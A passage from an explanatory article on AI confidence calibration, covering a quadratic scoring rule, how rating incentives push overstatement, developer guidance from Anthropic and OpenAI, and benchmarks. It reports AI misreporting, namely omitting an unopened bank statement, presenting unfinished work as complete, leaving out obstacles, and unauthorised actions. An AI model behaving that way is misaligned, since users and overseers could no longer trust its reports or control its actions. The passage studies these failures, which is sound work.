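where p is the stated probability of being right, and x is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the true chance is t, the average reward is

1 − t(1 − t) − (p − t)²

Only the last term depends on what the assistant says, and it is smallest when p equals t.

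In the earlier example, 80 of the 100 repaired spreadsheets are right. An assistant that says it is 100% sure of every file scores an average of 0.80. One that says it is 80% sure of every file is calibrated and scores 0.84. A third says it is 95% sure of 60 files, of which 57 are right, and 57.5% sure of the other 40, of which 23 are right. It scores about 0.87. The rule therefore rewards an assistant for telling users which files to check, as well as for being calibrated overall.

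Combining this reward with user ratings brings back some exaggeration. Suppose that ratings add b × p to the reward, because people like confidence, and that the scoring rule has weight w. The assistant then does best by stating

p = t + b / (2w)

up to a maximum of 100%. With b at 0.06 and w at 1, it overstates its chances by 3 percentage points. With w at 0.1, it overstates them by 30. A scoring rule also needs to know whether the answer was right, so it works best where checks are already possible, and it covers only confidence that the developer can turn into a number.

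### What developers ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both written down how their models should express confidence. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and to avoid conveying more or less confidence than it has. Anthropic also asks Claude to be honest about what it did and didn't do, how confident it is in its conclusions, and any mistakes it made. The report that left out the unopened bank statement would not meet this standard, even though everything in it was true.

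Under the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, models should be open about their knowledge, confidence, capabilities and actions, and should express uncertainty when it matters to the user's decision. The Spec ranks outcomes from best to worst as a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The quadratic rule puts the four kinds of answer in the same order, with scores of 1.00, 0.82, 0.67 and 0.10 if confident answers are stated at 95% and hedged ones at 57.5%. The Spec's ranking has no scores, so it doesn't determine how likely an answer must be to be right before a model should drop the hedge.

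Published tests cover some of the same behaviour but use their own definitions. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 leading models in 904 scenarios, with honesty as one of six categories. It scored the models using an AI whose judgements had first been compared with people's. Arena calls it "bluffing" when an agent presents unfinished work as complete though it could have disclosed the gap. Its Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, tracks "deceptive completion", unauthorised actions and false attribution in real sessions. OpenAI's own tests come closest to measuring whether a model reports on its work as its developer asks. In those tests, the company's newest models more often left out obstacles.
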